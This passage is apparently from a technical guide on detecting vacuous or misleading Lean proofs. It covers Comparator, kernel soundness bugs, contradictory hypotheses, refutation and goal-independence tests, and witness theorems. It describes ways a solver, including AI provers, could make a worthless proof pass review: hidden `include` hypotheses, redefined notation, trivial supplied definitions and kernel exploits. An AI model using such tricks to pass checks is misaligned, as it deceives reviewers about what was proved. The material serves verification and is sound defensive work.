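The tool `lean4checker` addresses the first problem. It reruns the kernel on the proofs that Lean stored while compiling the project, so it checks any theorem that skipped the kernel the first time. But it doesn't validate the format of the stored files, which an attacker could corrupt. It also doesn't detect redefined notation, which can make a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem mean something else.

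Comparator deals with both problems by starting from a statement that the reviewer trusts. The Lean developers built it with advice from the organizers of the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The reviewer writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof.
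2. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof.
3. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer, and exports the results.
4. It checks that the two statements are identical, including every definition they depend on.
5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms from a list the reviewer has approved, usually the standard three.
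6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

The reviewer must not compile the solution beforehand, because its code could rewrite the challenge file.

With the `--paranoid` option, comparator also runs several other kernels. One of them is con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche. For that reason there is also a version in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

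These checks do not test the challenge statement itself. If a reviewer put `algebra_56552` in a challenge file, the two-line proof from 0 = 1 would pass every step. If the reviewer instead used the ProverBench theorem and approved only the standard axioms, comparator would reject any proof that used `T10`. The theorem cannot be proved without added axioms, because the zero function is then a counterexample.

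Challenges in which the solver supplies a definition need extra care. Suppose a challenge is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It leaves a proposition P blank and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if P does. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore tells reviewers to check every supplied definition separately.

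### When False follows from no premises

A kernel bug differs from a contradiction among the premises because it can make False provable from no premises at all. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and its axiom report was empty, as the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to certain unused parameters of data types, which the kernel discarded without checking, so it could accept an expression of the wrong type. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. The disproof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. According to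 the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the kernel bug could be exploited even through comparator. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program and doesn't affect Lean's logic. The remedy is therefore to update every kernel and recheck old proofs, without changing the theorem statements. Independent kernels don't remove the risk entirely, since the notes for *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describe another kernel bug for which nanoda accepted the same false proof.

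### Contradictions inside structures and type classes

A theorem can have easily overlooked premises even when the kernel is sound and the proof uses only standard axioms. Lean authors often bundle objects and conditions into a structure. A theorem about an arbitrary member of the structure assumes all of those conditions, although its statement names only the structure. A type class is a structure that authors write in square brackets and that Lean tries to fill in automatically when someone applies the theorem.

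Consider an attempt to define a field, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division:

```
class NaiveField (F : Type)
    extends CommRing F, Nontrivial F where
  inv : F → F
  mul_inv : ∀ x : F, x * inv x = 1

theorem two_add_two (F : Type) [NaiveField F] :
    2 + 2 = 5 := by
  have h := NaiveField.mul_inv (0 : F)
  simp at h
```

`CommRing` provides addition, subtraction and multiplication, and `Nontrivial` requires at least two different elements. The last two lines of the class provide an inverse for each x and require that x times its inverse be 1. This condition mistakenly includes x = 0, where it becomes 0 = 1. That contradicts `Nontrivial`, so no naive field exists. The theorem's proof uses this contradiction to show that 2 + 2 = 5 whenever F is a naive field. Mathlib's definition of a field requires the condition only for x ≠ 0.

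Lean accepts the class because a type can be empty, as `False` is. The axiom report for `two_add_two` contains no added axiom because the conditions of a class are inputs to the theorem, like hypotheses. Comparator will also accept the proof if the challenge file contains the same class.

People discover the mistake when they try to use the theorem. To apply it to the rational numbers, they first have to show that the rationals are a naive field, which requires a proof that 0 = 1. But nobody will attempt this if nobody uses the theorem, and a project's main theorem may never be used. If someone fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean will accept the rationals as a naive field, and every theorem that relies on this will have `sorryAx` in its axiom report.

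Classes that are satisfiable separately can also contradict each other. Here is the beginning of a theorem about a field that is both ordered and algebraically closed, meaning that every non-constant polynomial has a root:

```
theorem t (F : Type) [Field F] [LinearOrder F]
    [IsStrictOrderedRing F] [IsAlgClosed F] : ...
```

A field can be ordered, like the real numbers, or algebraically closed, like the complex numbers, but not both. An algebraically closed field contains an x with x² = −1, but in an ordered field squares are never negative, and −1 is negative.

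Sometimes it takes a substantial theorem to show that assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a structure assigns a length to every set of real numbers and requires that the interval from 0 to 1 has length 1, that moving a set along the line doesn't change its length, and that the lengths of a sequence of non-overlapping sets add up to the length of their union. Giuseppe Vitali proved in 1905 that no assignment satisfies all these conditions, even though each is an ordinary property of length. The proof uses the axiom of choice, which Lean provides through `Classical.choice`. Mathlib avoids the problem by requiring lengths to add up only for a restricted family of sets.

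The automated checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote also miss conditions inside a structure when they examine an expression that uses it. Their paper describes the resulting false alarms, such as a warning about division by zero when a field of the structure already guarantees a nonzero denominator. The same limitation could hide a contradiction between two fields.

An author can also place an ordinary hypothesis well away from the theorem. Rute mentions inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way to make a worthless proof look convincing. For example:

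```
variable (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0)
include h

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The `include` line adds `h` to every theorem that follows. If that line is hundreds of lines earlier, the theorem seems to prove 2 = 5 outright. The axiom report won't show `h`, but `#check @two_eq_five` prints the full statement, including the hypothesis n < 0. Comparator would reject the proof if the challenge file stated the theorem without that hypothesis.

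For a structure or class such as `NaiveField`, `#print NaiveField` lists the fields, and a reader can repeat the command for each class it extends. The output shows the conditions but not whether anything satisfies them. Constructing a member of the structure in Lean, with a proof of every condition, can show that something does. Daura Serrano and colleagues skipped this step for the Wolf spaces.

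## Trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses

Neither an axiom report nor comparator tests a theorem's own hypotheses. The refutation test does this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with False and looking for a proof of the result. Here is the test on `algebra_56552`, the theorem about divisor sums whose hypothesis fails at n = 0:

```
theorem algebra_56552_test (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
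    False := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The two-line proof from before still works, so the hypothesis implies False and the original theorem is vacuous.

### Running the test

1. Print the full statement with `#check @algebra_56552`, so as not to miss hypotheses from earlier in the file.
2. Move any conditions in the conclusion into the hypotheses. Lean lets an author write `theorem t : ∀ x : ℤ, x < 0 → x > 0 → x = 7`, with everything after the colon. Replacing all of that with False would delete the contradictory conditions too.
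3. Replace what is left of the conclusion, here `x = 7`, with False.
4. Look for a proof by hand, with tactics or with an AI prover.
5. Run the axiom report on any proof that turns up. If the report lists `sorryAx` or an added axiom, False may have come from there and not from the hypotheses.

A proof that passes the last step shows that the hypotheses are contradictory, whether a person or a program found it. The only remaining question is whether the author intended the contradiction, as in the theorem that no rational number squares to 2.

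The test also covers conditions inside structures and type classes, because the variable that carries them stays in the statement. For `NaiveField`, the faulty definition of a field that comparator would accept, it looks like this:

```
theorem no_naive_field (F : Type) [NaiveField F] :
    False := by
  have h := NaiveField.mul_inv (0 : F)
  simp at h
```

### Hypothesis rejection in DeepSeek-Prover

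In 2024 Xin and colleagues used the refutation test on a large scale to clean the training data for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover. They collected 869,659 problems from the web, mostly from high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions, and had the model translate them into Lean. Some of the resulting statements were provable only because their hypotheses were contradictory. In one of them, the conclusion was θ = 5π/3. With False in its place, the statement has a one-line proof:

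```
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h0 : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
    (h1 : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    False := by
  simpa using h0 1
```

The proof applies `h0` to z = 1, which gives 1 = −1. No single z could satisfy the condition either, although "for every z" looks like the familiar mistake of applying a condition to all objects instead of one. If z² = −1, then z³ = −z, so z³ = −1 forces z to be 1, whose square is not −1. Deleting `h0` would make the theorem false, because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3.

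Xin's team called the method hypothesis rejection. The model tried to prove False from the hypotheses of each statement, and the team discarded any statement for which it found a proof. In a second filter, the model graded every statement on a five-point scale, and the team dropped those with the two lowest grades. The two filters together left 712,073 statements. The paper gives no separate count for hypothesis rejection, so we can't tell how many of the roughly 158,000 statements removed were contradictory.

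The filter could catch only the contradictions that the model was able to prove, so harder ones would have stayed in the data. DeepSeek-Prover was small even for its time, with 7 billion parameters, and solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each.

### Using fixed tactics instead of an AI prover

VacuousCheck, one of the automated checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, uses no AI model. It tries to prove not-H, where H stands for the hypotheses, which in Lean is the same as deriving False from H. Its two tactics are `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on integers and natural numbers, and the simplifier `simp`. The check needs little enough compute to run on thousands of problems.

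The paper's example has an integer x with x < 0 and x > 0, which `omega` refutes at once. These tactics are much less useful for `algebra_56552` or the CombiBench problem about periodic words, because in both the contradiction appears only at 0, and neither tactic searches for values to plug in. Before running the tactics, a reviewer can add a few instances of each "for all" hypothesis, such as the cases 0, 1 and −1. This is safe because every instance follows from the hypothesis.

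*ProofPatch* runs a similar check on every statement before a reviewer opens it. It replaces the conclusion with False and tries nine automatic tactics, including `omega` and `simp`. It also reruns the theorem's existing proof on the changed statement, because the proof of a vacuous theorem may already contain the contradiction.

### The goal-independence test

The goal-independence test uses only the existing proof. Mei and Douglas replace the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a proposition about which nothing is known, and check whether the old proof still compiles. The two-line proof of `algebra_56552` still compiles because it never mentions divisibility.

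Mei and Douglas describe contradictory hypotheses as the most likely explanation when this happens. If `VacQ` can be any proposition and the proof uses only the standard axioms, that is the only explanation, because the proof must also work when `VacQ` is False, which means the hypotheses imply False.

An ordinary proof by contradiction does not set off the test. Here is one:

```
theorem small (n : ℕ) (h : n * n < 9) : n < 3 := by
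  by_contra hn
  have h3 : 3 ≤ n := by omega
  have h9 : 3 * 3 ≤ n * n := Nat.mul_le_mul h3 h3
  omega
```

The tactic `by_contra` assumes the opposite of the conclusion, so `hn` means that n is not below 3. The next line uses `hn` to show that n is at least 3, which makes n² at least 9 and contradicts `h`. If `VacQ` replaces the conclusion, `hn` means only that `VacQ` is false. That gives no information about n, so the proof correctly fails on the next line.

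But the test can also miss a vacuous theorem:

```
theorem missed (x y : ℕ) (h1 : x < y) (h2 : y < x) :
    x < y + 1 :=
  Nat.lt_succ_of_lt h1
```

The hypotheses `h1` and `h2` contradict each other, but the proof doesn't use the contradiction. It derives x < y + 1 from `h1` alone, using a library theorem that cannot prove `VacQ`. The refutation test would still detect the contradiction, because `omega` can derive False from the two hypotheses.

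The check can miss even a proof that does use the contradiction. Suppose the proof of `algebra_56552` began with `intro n`, which introduces the n in the conclusion "for every n, n divides aₙ". This line would be unnecessary but would not break the original proof. With `VacQ` as the conclusion, there is no n to introduce, so Lean would report an error before the proof reached the contradiction.

### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

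Mei and Douglas developed the test because of entry 7.13.5 of the NIST library of mathematical functions. It concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), which is the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. C has infinitely many zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximations in which the real part of the nth zero is close to √(4n − 1) and the imaginary part shrinks toward 0.

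The Lean version has a sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … and four hypotheses:

- `hzero`: every entry is a zero of C.
- `hquad`: every entry is in the first quadrant.
- `hmono`: the real parts are strictly increasing.
- `hall`: every zero in the first quadrant appears in the sequence.

The mistake is in `hmono`, which orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value. It leads to a contradiction as follows:

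1. The zeros have a mirror symmetry. If x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix.
2. Zeros far from the origin have imaginary parts close to 0. Their mirror images are therefore zeros with real parts close to 0, and these are also in the first quadrant.
3. One of these mirror images has a smaller real part than z₀.
4. By `hall`, it appears somewhere in the sequence. By `hmono`, no entry has a smaller real part than z₀.

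The statement passed the back-translation check and every method that Mei and Douglas used for comparison, including direct judgments by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the vacuity check flagged it, but they added that check after a review of the proof had revealed the contradiction. The case shows that the vacuity check can catch an error that language models miss, but not how often it will do so on new statements.

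Changing "real part" to "absolute value" in `hmono` would leave the theorem vacuous. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list containing both cannot have strictly increasing absolute values. Allowing ties would remove the contradiction but make the theorem false, since the mirror images don't fit the approximations. The list has to leave out the mirror images, for example by including only zeros whose imaginary part is smaller than their real part.

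### Flags and false alarms

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check includes the goal-independence test and a simpler test that flags statements provable by trivial methods such as `rfl` or `simp`. They ran the whole check on three existing datasets, including Beyond Compilation, which consists of graduate-level problems, and RLM25, which comes from six research-level Lean projects and has no correctness labels. Experts reviewed the flagged statements that weren't already labeled incorrect.

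| Dataset | Statements | Flags | Already labeled incorrect | New defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | 351 | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 367 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 621 | 12 | no labels | 4 | 8 |

We can learn little about the goal-independence test from these figures. The test needs a finished proof, and neither Beyond Compilation nor ProofNet had finished proofs, so all 27 of their flags came from the simpler part. A statement that `simp` can prove may just be easy, which would explain many of the false alarms. The paper doesn't break down the RLM25 flags.

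Mei and Douglas also planted errors in statements from their own library. In 20 cases the error was an impossible hypothesis, and the vacuity check flagged none of them. The paper doesn't explain why. The check may have missed them because the altered statements had no finished proofs, or because they kept their original proofs, which don't use the impossible hypothesis. When language models judged the statements, GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 19, although both had accepted the Fresnel theorem. Planted contradictions are probably easier to notice than ones that arise by accident.

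The vacuity check is nearly free because it makes no calls to an AI model, while the back-translation check cost about 7 cents per statement and the numerical check about 20 cents. It therefore makes sense to run the goal-independence test on every finished proof, as long as nobody treats a failure to find a contradiction as evidence that the hypotheses are consistent.

### Two ways to negate a theorem

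AI provers often work on a statement and its negation at the same time, so that they don't waste effort on false statements. A theorem of the form "for every x, if H then P" can be negated in two ways:

- The inner negation keeps the hypotheses and negates the conclusion: "for every x, if H then not P".
- The outer negation negates everything: "it is not true that for every x, if H then P". To prove it, one has to show that there is a case where H holds and P fails.

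The claim that every prime number is odd is false. Its inner negation, that no prime number is odd, is also false. Its outer negation, that some prime number is not odd, is true because 2 is prime and even.

The two negations also behave differently when the hypotheses are contradictory:

| | Theorem | Inner negation | Outer negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H never holds | true | true | false |
| H can hold, and P is then always true | true | false | false |
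| H can hold, and P is then always false | false | true | true |
| H can hold, and P is then sometimes true | false | false | true |

If no x satisfies H, the theorem and its inner negation are both vacuously true. Conversely, if a prover proves both, H must be contradictory, because any x that satisfied H would make P both true and false. Combining the two proofs gives the proof of False from H that the refutation test searches for.

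DeepSeek-Prover used the inner negation. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of their statements were still incorrect after filtering, so they ran two searches on each statement, one for a proof of P from the hypotheses and one for a proof of not-P. Both searches stopped as soon as one succeeded. They claim that a proof of one side conclusively shows that the other is unprovable, but this is true only if the hypotheses are consistent. If the hypotheses are contradictory, both sides are provable, and stopping after the first proof prevents the search from finding the second, which would have exposed the contradiction. The team then trained the model on proofs from both sides, so a statement with contradictory hypotheses that got past hypothesis rejection could enter the training data as an apparently valid result.

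A theorem and its outer negation cannot both be true, so a proof of one rules out the other. Proofs of both would point to a bad axiom or a bug in the kernel.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used the outer negation in *FaithformBench* to study how AI translators handle incorrect reasoning. They made correct steps wrong and checked whether the Lean versions were wrong too. One step began with a real number x such that 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a 45 to 51. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the false step became a true but vacuous theorem. A search for a proof of the inner negation would also have succeeded, making the theorem look false. The outer negation has no proof, because there is no x to serve as a counterexample.

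The instructions for the AI prover in *h1* (2026) also favor the outer negation. To disprove a theorem, the model has to move every variable and hypothesis inside the negation. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which covers formal versions of the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*, allows both ways of refuting a step. It justifies them by assuming that neither the axioms of geometry nor the theorem's hypotheses lead to False. Only the inner negation needs the assumption about the hypotheses, since consistent axioms are enough for the outer one.

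The opposite mistake is to treat contradictory hypotheses as a sign that a goal cannot be proved. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof agent for Rocq. After certain steps, a language model judges whether the remaining goals are provable, and the agent undoes the step if the model judges that they are not. One example in the model's instructions has the hypotheses n = 0 and n = 1 and the goal n + 1 = 2. The instructions call such a goal "practically unprovable" and state that a valid proof could never reach it.

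The goal is easy to prove by explosion, and valid proofs often reach goals with contradictory hypotheses. Suppose a proof has the hypothesis n = 1 and splits into the cases n = 0 and n > 0. The first case contradicts the hypothesis, and that contradiction proves it. An agent that followed the example would undo the case split, which is a valid step. The judging step still helped overall, since the agent proved 138 of 200 sampled theorems with it and 128 without it.

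### Finding the hypotheses that conflict

Once a set of hypotheses turns out to be contradictory, someone has to find the faulty one. A theorem may have a dozen hypotheses of which only two conflict. The following procedure narrows them down:

1. Start with all the hypotheses and a proof of False.
2. Remove one hypothesis and try to prove False from the rest.
3. If that works, leave the hypothesis out. If not, put it back.
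4. Repeat until every hypothesis has had a turn.

In the Fresnel theorem, this leaves only `hmono` and `hall`. The mirror images give infinitely many zeros whose real parts are smaller than that of any chosen zero. `hall` puts all of them in the sequence, and `hmono` requires them to come before the chosen zero, which is impossible because only finitely many entries come before any entry. Each hypothesis is satisfiable without the other, so the author has to change at least one.

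The result can depend on the order of removal. Consider these four hypotheses about natural numbers:

```
(h1 : x < y) (h2 : y < z) (h3 : z < x) (h4 : y < x)
```

If the procedure goes from `h1` to `h4`, it ends with `h1` and `h4`, which contradict each other directly. In the reverse order, it removes `h4` first and ends with `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, which form a circle. Removing any hypothesis from either set makes that set consistent, but the first set is smaller. With few hypotheses, a reviewer can find the smallest set by testing each hypothesis alone, then every pair, then every group of three. The test should be run again after each repair, because correcting `h4` would leave the circle in place.

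If one hypothesis mentions a proof that another supplies, removing only the second makes the statement meaningless, and *ProofPatch* does not allow it. The two have to be removed together. A hypothesis that joins several conditions with "and" should be split first. In the DeepSeek-Prover example, each of the three conditions in `h0` is contradictory by itself, including the condition that z² = −1 for every z.

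Weakening a hypothesis instead of removing it can also help. For instance, *ProofPatch* can change < to ≤. If the contradiction then disappears, the problem is probably in a boundary case.

### What a failed search means

If the search for a proof of False fails, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the prover may have been too weak or run out of time. Suppose a theorem assumes that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z are positive natural numbers and n is a natural number greater than 2. Deriving False from these hypotheses means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The hypotheses look consistent, and `omega` and `simp` would not find the contradiction.

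Searching for longer doesn't guarantee an answer either. A program that checked all possible proofs in order of length would eventually find a contradiction if one were provable, but otherwise it would run forever. While it was still running, an observer couldn't tell whether it would ever find one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also shows that some hypotheses can be unsatisfiable without Lean being able to prove it.

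Cornish and colleagues therefore record a result as inconclusive when their prover proves neither a statement nor its outer negation. The instructions in *h1* warn the model against the related mistake of concluding that a theorem must be false because its proof seems too hard.

This uncertainty also affects the procedure for narrowing down a contradiction. If the prover fails after a hypothesis is removed, the procedure puts that hypothesis back, even though the remaining ones may still be contradictory but harder to refute. The final set is certainly contradictory, because the prover derived False from it, but it may include hypotheses unrelated to the contradiction.

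A reviewer can roughly judge how informative a failed search is by planting a contradiction of similar difficulty in the same theorem. If the prover misses it, the earlier failure means very little. If the prover finds it, the earlier failure is weak evidence that the original hypotheses are consistent. Proving that they are satisfiable requires an example in which they all hold. A person can construct one, or a model finder, a program that searches for such examples, can sometimes find one.

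## Showing that the hypotheses can all hold

To show that a theorem's hypotheses can all hold, it is enough to give one example that satisfies them all, called a witness. A failed search for a contradiction leaves the question open. Lean can check the witness if the author states a separate theorem that objects satisfying the hypotheses exist, and proves it by giving specific ones.

### Writing a witness theorem

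The witness theorem is the original statement with "there exists" in front of every variable, the hypotheses joined with "and", and the conclusion deleted.

Take the contradictory competition problem about quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c, whose other conditions rule out a positive b. Suppose an author repairs it by letting b be any integer. This theorem confirms that the new conditions can hold:

```
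theorem quadratic_witness :
    ∃ (a b c : ℤ) (p q : ℕ), 0 < a ∧ 0 < c ∧
      p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p < q ∧
      a * p ^ 2 + b * p + c = 17 ∧
      a * q ^ 2 + b * q + c = 17 ∧
      a * (p + q) ^ 2 + b * (p + q) + c = 47 :=
  ⟨5, -25, 47, 2, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The last line supplies the values a = 5, b = −25, c = 47, p = 2 and q = 3. The arithmetic tactic `norm_num` then checks every condition, for example that 5 · 4 − 25 · 2 + 47 = 17. If the list still contained `0 < b`, no values would work, and anyone looking for some would soon find that b is negative.

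The witness theorem is a proof that some objects satisfy H. The refutation test is an attempt to prove the negation, that every choice of objects satisfying H leads to False. A proof of one therefore rules out the other. The witness theorem needs its own axiom report, because `sorry` can "prove" that anything exists.

A single witness has to satisfy all the hypotheses. For example, x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy x < y, and x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy y < x, but these separate assignments don't show that both hypotheses can hold together.

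A hypothesis that begins with "for all" also needs a proof that covers every case. In the repaired theorem about divisor sums, the values 2, 2, 6 and 12 fit the first four equations, but a witness theorem requires the general argument about repeated blocks in binary strings. Formalizing that argument could take longer than proving the repaired theorem.

### Constructing a member of a structure

If the hypotheses are the conditions of a structure or type class, the witness is a member of it. The faulty class `NaiveField` has no members, because it requires 0 to have an inverse. Here is a repaired version, with a proof that the rational numbers satisfy it:

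```
class RepairedField (F : Type)
    extends CommRing F, Nontrivial F where
  inv : F → F
  mul_inv : ∀ x : F, x ≠ 0 → x * inv x = 1

instance : RepairedField ℚ where
  inv x := x⁻¹
  mul_inv x hx := mul_inv_cancel₀ hx
```

The keyword `instance` declares that a particular type meets the conditions of a class. *SITA* (2025), a framework for applying general theorems to concrete cases, explains that every theorem about the class then applies to that type. Mathlib already contains proofs that the rationals are a commutative ring with at least two elements, so Lean fills in those parts. The author supplies the inverse and a library theorem that x times 1/x is 1 when x isn't 0. For `NaiveField`, the last line would have to work without `hx`, the assumption that x isn't 0, and no definition of `inv` makes that possible.

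Mathlib once enforced a weak form of this test. In Lean 3, a linter, a program that checks for questionable code, flagged each new type whose author had not shown that it had a member. Nobody rewrote the linter for Lean 4. In the online discussion *nonempty instance linter #5171* (Morrison, 2025), Kim Morrison proposed deleting the remaining notes about its absence. Morrison argued that the linter sometimes revealed a wrong definition, but that anyone who did something nontrivial with the definition would soon discover the mistake anyway.

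Yaël Dillies replied with a definition that had stayed wrong for years. It described random graphs in which each possible edge appears with probability p, but it counted an edge from a vertex to itself as possible. These graphs can't contain such loops, so nothing satisfies the definition if p is above 0 and there is at least one vertex. But Dillies doubted the linter would have helped. Proving that random graphs exist requires a construction from probability theory that Mathlib didn't yet have, so Dillies would probably have switched the linter off for this definition.

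Kyle Miller recalled another problem, that people wrote useless examples just to satisfy the linter. The maintainers deleted the notes, so Mathlib now relies on its users to discover empty definitions. This works better for a heavily used library than for an AI-written file that nobody builds on.

### Witnesses that are too easy

Some witnesses are correct and still tell a reviewer almost nothing. The inequality about a cyclic list of numbers, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues use in a prompt as an example of contradictory premises, has these variables and hypotheses:

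```
{n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n + 1) → ℝ)
(ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0)
```

`ha` requires the list to be strictly increasing and `han` requires its last entry to equal its first, so they can't both hold when n ≥ 1. But when n = 0, the only entry is a(0), and setting a(0) = 1 satisfies the hypotheses.

The premises are satisfiable, so the theorem isn't strictly vacuous, but it is still useless. The last entry is only meant to repeat the first, so n = 0 represents an empty list. The Lean version therefore covers only the empty list, while the inequality in the source is about lists of any length.

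The refutation test also fails to detect the fault, because the hypotheses hold at n = 0 and so no proof of False exists. If a reviewer adds the hypothesis `0 < n`, there is a short proof of False, because `ha` gives a(0) < a(n), which contradicts `han`.

A useful witness therefore has to be typical of the cases the author had in mind. One way to enforce this is to fix a reasonable size in advance, such as n = 3. A stronger way is to require a witness for every size:

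```
∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∃ a : Fin (n + 1) → ℝ,
  StrictMono a ∧ a n = a 0
```

This is false because it fails when n = 1. If the author fixes the theorem by requiring only the first n entries to be in order, the list 1, 2, …, n, 1 satisfies the hypotheses for every positive n.

A reviewer has to judge which witnesses are typical, because that depends on the source. Common atypical ones are the empty set, the one-element group, the zero function, and a probability of 0 or 1. Dillies's faulty definition has a witness when p = 0, the graph with no edges, but asking for one with p = 1/2 would have exposed the mistake.

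In *lintsprint 6 Oct* (Commelin, 2020), a discussion among Mathlib contributors who were clearing the old linter's warnings, Heather Macbeth needed an example of a closed set and used the empty set. Miller observed that the linter accepted any example, even one that existed only under extra conditions. This was reasonable for the linter's main purpose, which was to remind authors to register obvious examples, but it makes the linter a poor test of whether a definition means what it should.

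Hardware engineers face a similar problem when they check designs with automated tools. A typical requirement is that every request eventually gets a reply. A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies this requirement vacuously. *LASA* (2025), which covers AI-written requirements for chip security, describes a search for an "interesting witness", a run of the system that satisfies the requirement non-vacuously, which here means a run containing a request followed by a reply. For the finite systems that these tools check, unlike for Lean theorems in general, an algorithm can always decide whether a witness exists, although it may be slow.

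### Testing a theorem by using it

A witness theorem has a practical weakness: someone has to copy the hypotheses into it. The copy may leave out a condition from an earlier `variable` line, or correct a typo without anyone noticing. Applying the original theorem to particular objects avoids the copying. Here is `chain`, the theorem that x < y and y < z imply x < z, applied to 1, 2 and 3:

```
example : 1 < 3 :=
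  chain 1 2 3 (by decide) (by decide)
```

Lean requires proofs of 1 < 2 and 2 < 3, and the tactic `decide` proves both by calculation. With `chain_typo` in place of `chain`, the second requirement becomes 2 < 1 and the line fails, as it would with any other three numbers.

This also works for benchmark statements that have `sorry` in place of a proof, because Lean still requires proofs of the hypotheses. The conclusion has to be checked separately, since `sorry` makes Lean accept even a false one. If it is wrong for a familiar example, the statement is false.

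Large projects apply the same idea to definitions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, asks contributors to test each new definition with small theorems about how it should behave. The collection has 2,144 of these test statements, 98% of them proved. It also includes easy special cases of open conjectures, because a disproof of an easy case suggests that a definition is wrong. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, still found at least 14 that didn't match their sources.

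The Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in 2022, used such tests to persuade outsiders that its main theorem meant what it appeared to mean. The project checked a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, which states that certain Ext groups are all zero. Commelin and Topaz (2023) explain in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that a dishonest author could have made the theorem trivial by defining every Ext group to be zero. The project therefore included a folder of examples. One proves that a particular Ext group, built from the integers modulo n, is a copy of the integers modulo n. That group isn't zero for n > 1, so the project can't have used the trivial definition.

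Commelin and Topaz argue that a reader can check a few such examples much more easily than the several thousand definitions the theorem uses. They call this abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, and don't present it as proof. A set of examples can miss a case in which a definition goes wrong.

A test in the same folder also proves a fact about how lengths scale in every p-Banach space, one of the types of object in the theorem. This fact would hold even if there were no p-Banach spaces. To rule that out, some test has to construct one.

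### Hypotheses with no known witness

Sometimes whether a witness exists is an open research problem. One example is a graph with 266 vertices, each joined to exactly 45 others, in which any two joined vertices have no common neighbors and any two unjoined vertices have exactly nine. A simple count doesn't rule out such a graph. Each of a vertex's 45 neighbors has 44 further neighbors, which makes 45 × 44 = 1,980 links to the remaining 220 vertices. Each of those 220 must receive nine links, and 220 × 9 is also 1,980.

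*Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves in Lean that no such graph exists, using 258 proof modules and only the three standard axioms. Any theorem that assumes such a graph exists is therefore vacuous, but neither a quick refutation test nor a careful reading would have revealed this.

For a conjecture, the only known examples that satisfy the hypotheses may be uninformative. *Formal Conjectures* lists as open a 1974 conjecture by Robin Hartshorne about vector bundles of rank 2, which attach a two-dimensional space to each point of a larger space. The conjecture is that on projective spaces of dimension 7 or more, every such bundle splits into two bundles of rank 1. A bundle made by combining two bundles of rank 1 satisfies the hypotheses, but it obviously splits. Any other example would be a bundle that doesn't split, so a reviewer who insisted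 on one would be asking for a counterexample to the conjecture.

When a hypothesis contains no objects to choose, the only way to show that it holds is to prove it. In the Lean proof about the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture, the geometric hypotheses describe a space, and a Wolf space would be a witness for them. But the proof also assumes up to 17 results from the literature, which are complete statements with no objects to choose, each either true or false.

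Daura Serrano and colleagues originally assumed 48 results, then removed many of them one at a time by proving them in Lean. Only the remaining 17 still pose a risk of contradiction. They also asked an AI agent to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, one beyond their theorem. They believed this was out of reach, but contradictory hypotheses would have made it provable by explosion. The agent failed, which, like any failed search for a contradiction, is weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent.

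### Consistency relative to another system

A witness theorem is itself a Lean proof, so if Lean is inconsistent, the theorem does not show that the hypotheses are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a system can express the claim that it contains no proof of False as a statement about numbers that encode proofs, but it cannot prove that statement.

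A system's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency by explosion.

Mathematicians can still prove that system A is consistent if system B is. The usual method is to interpret A inside B:

1. Translate the basic terms of A into terms of B.
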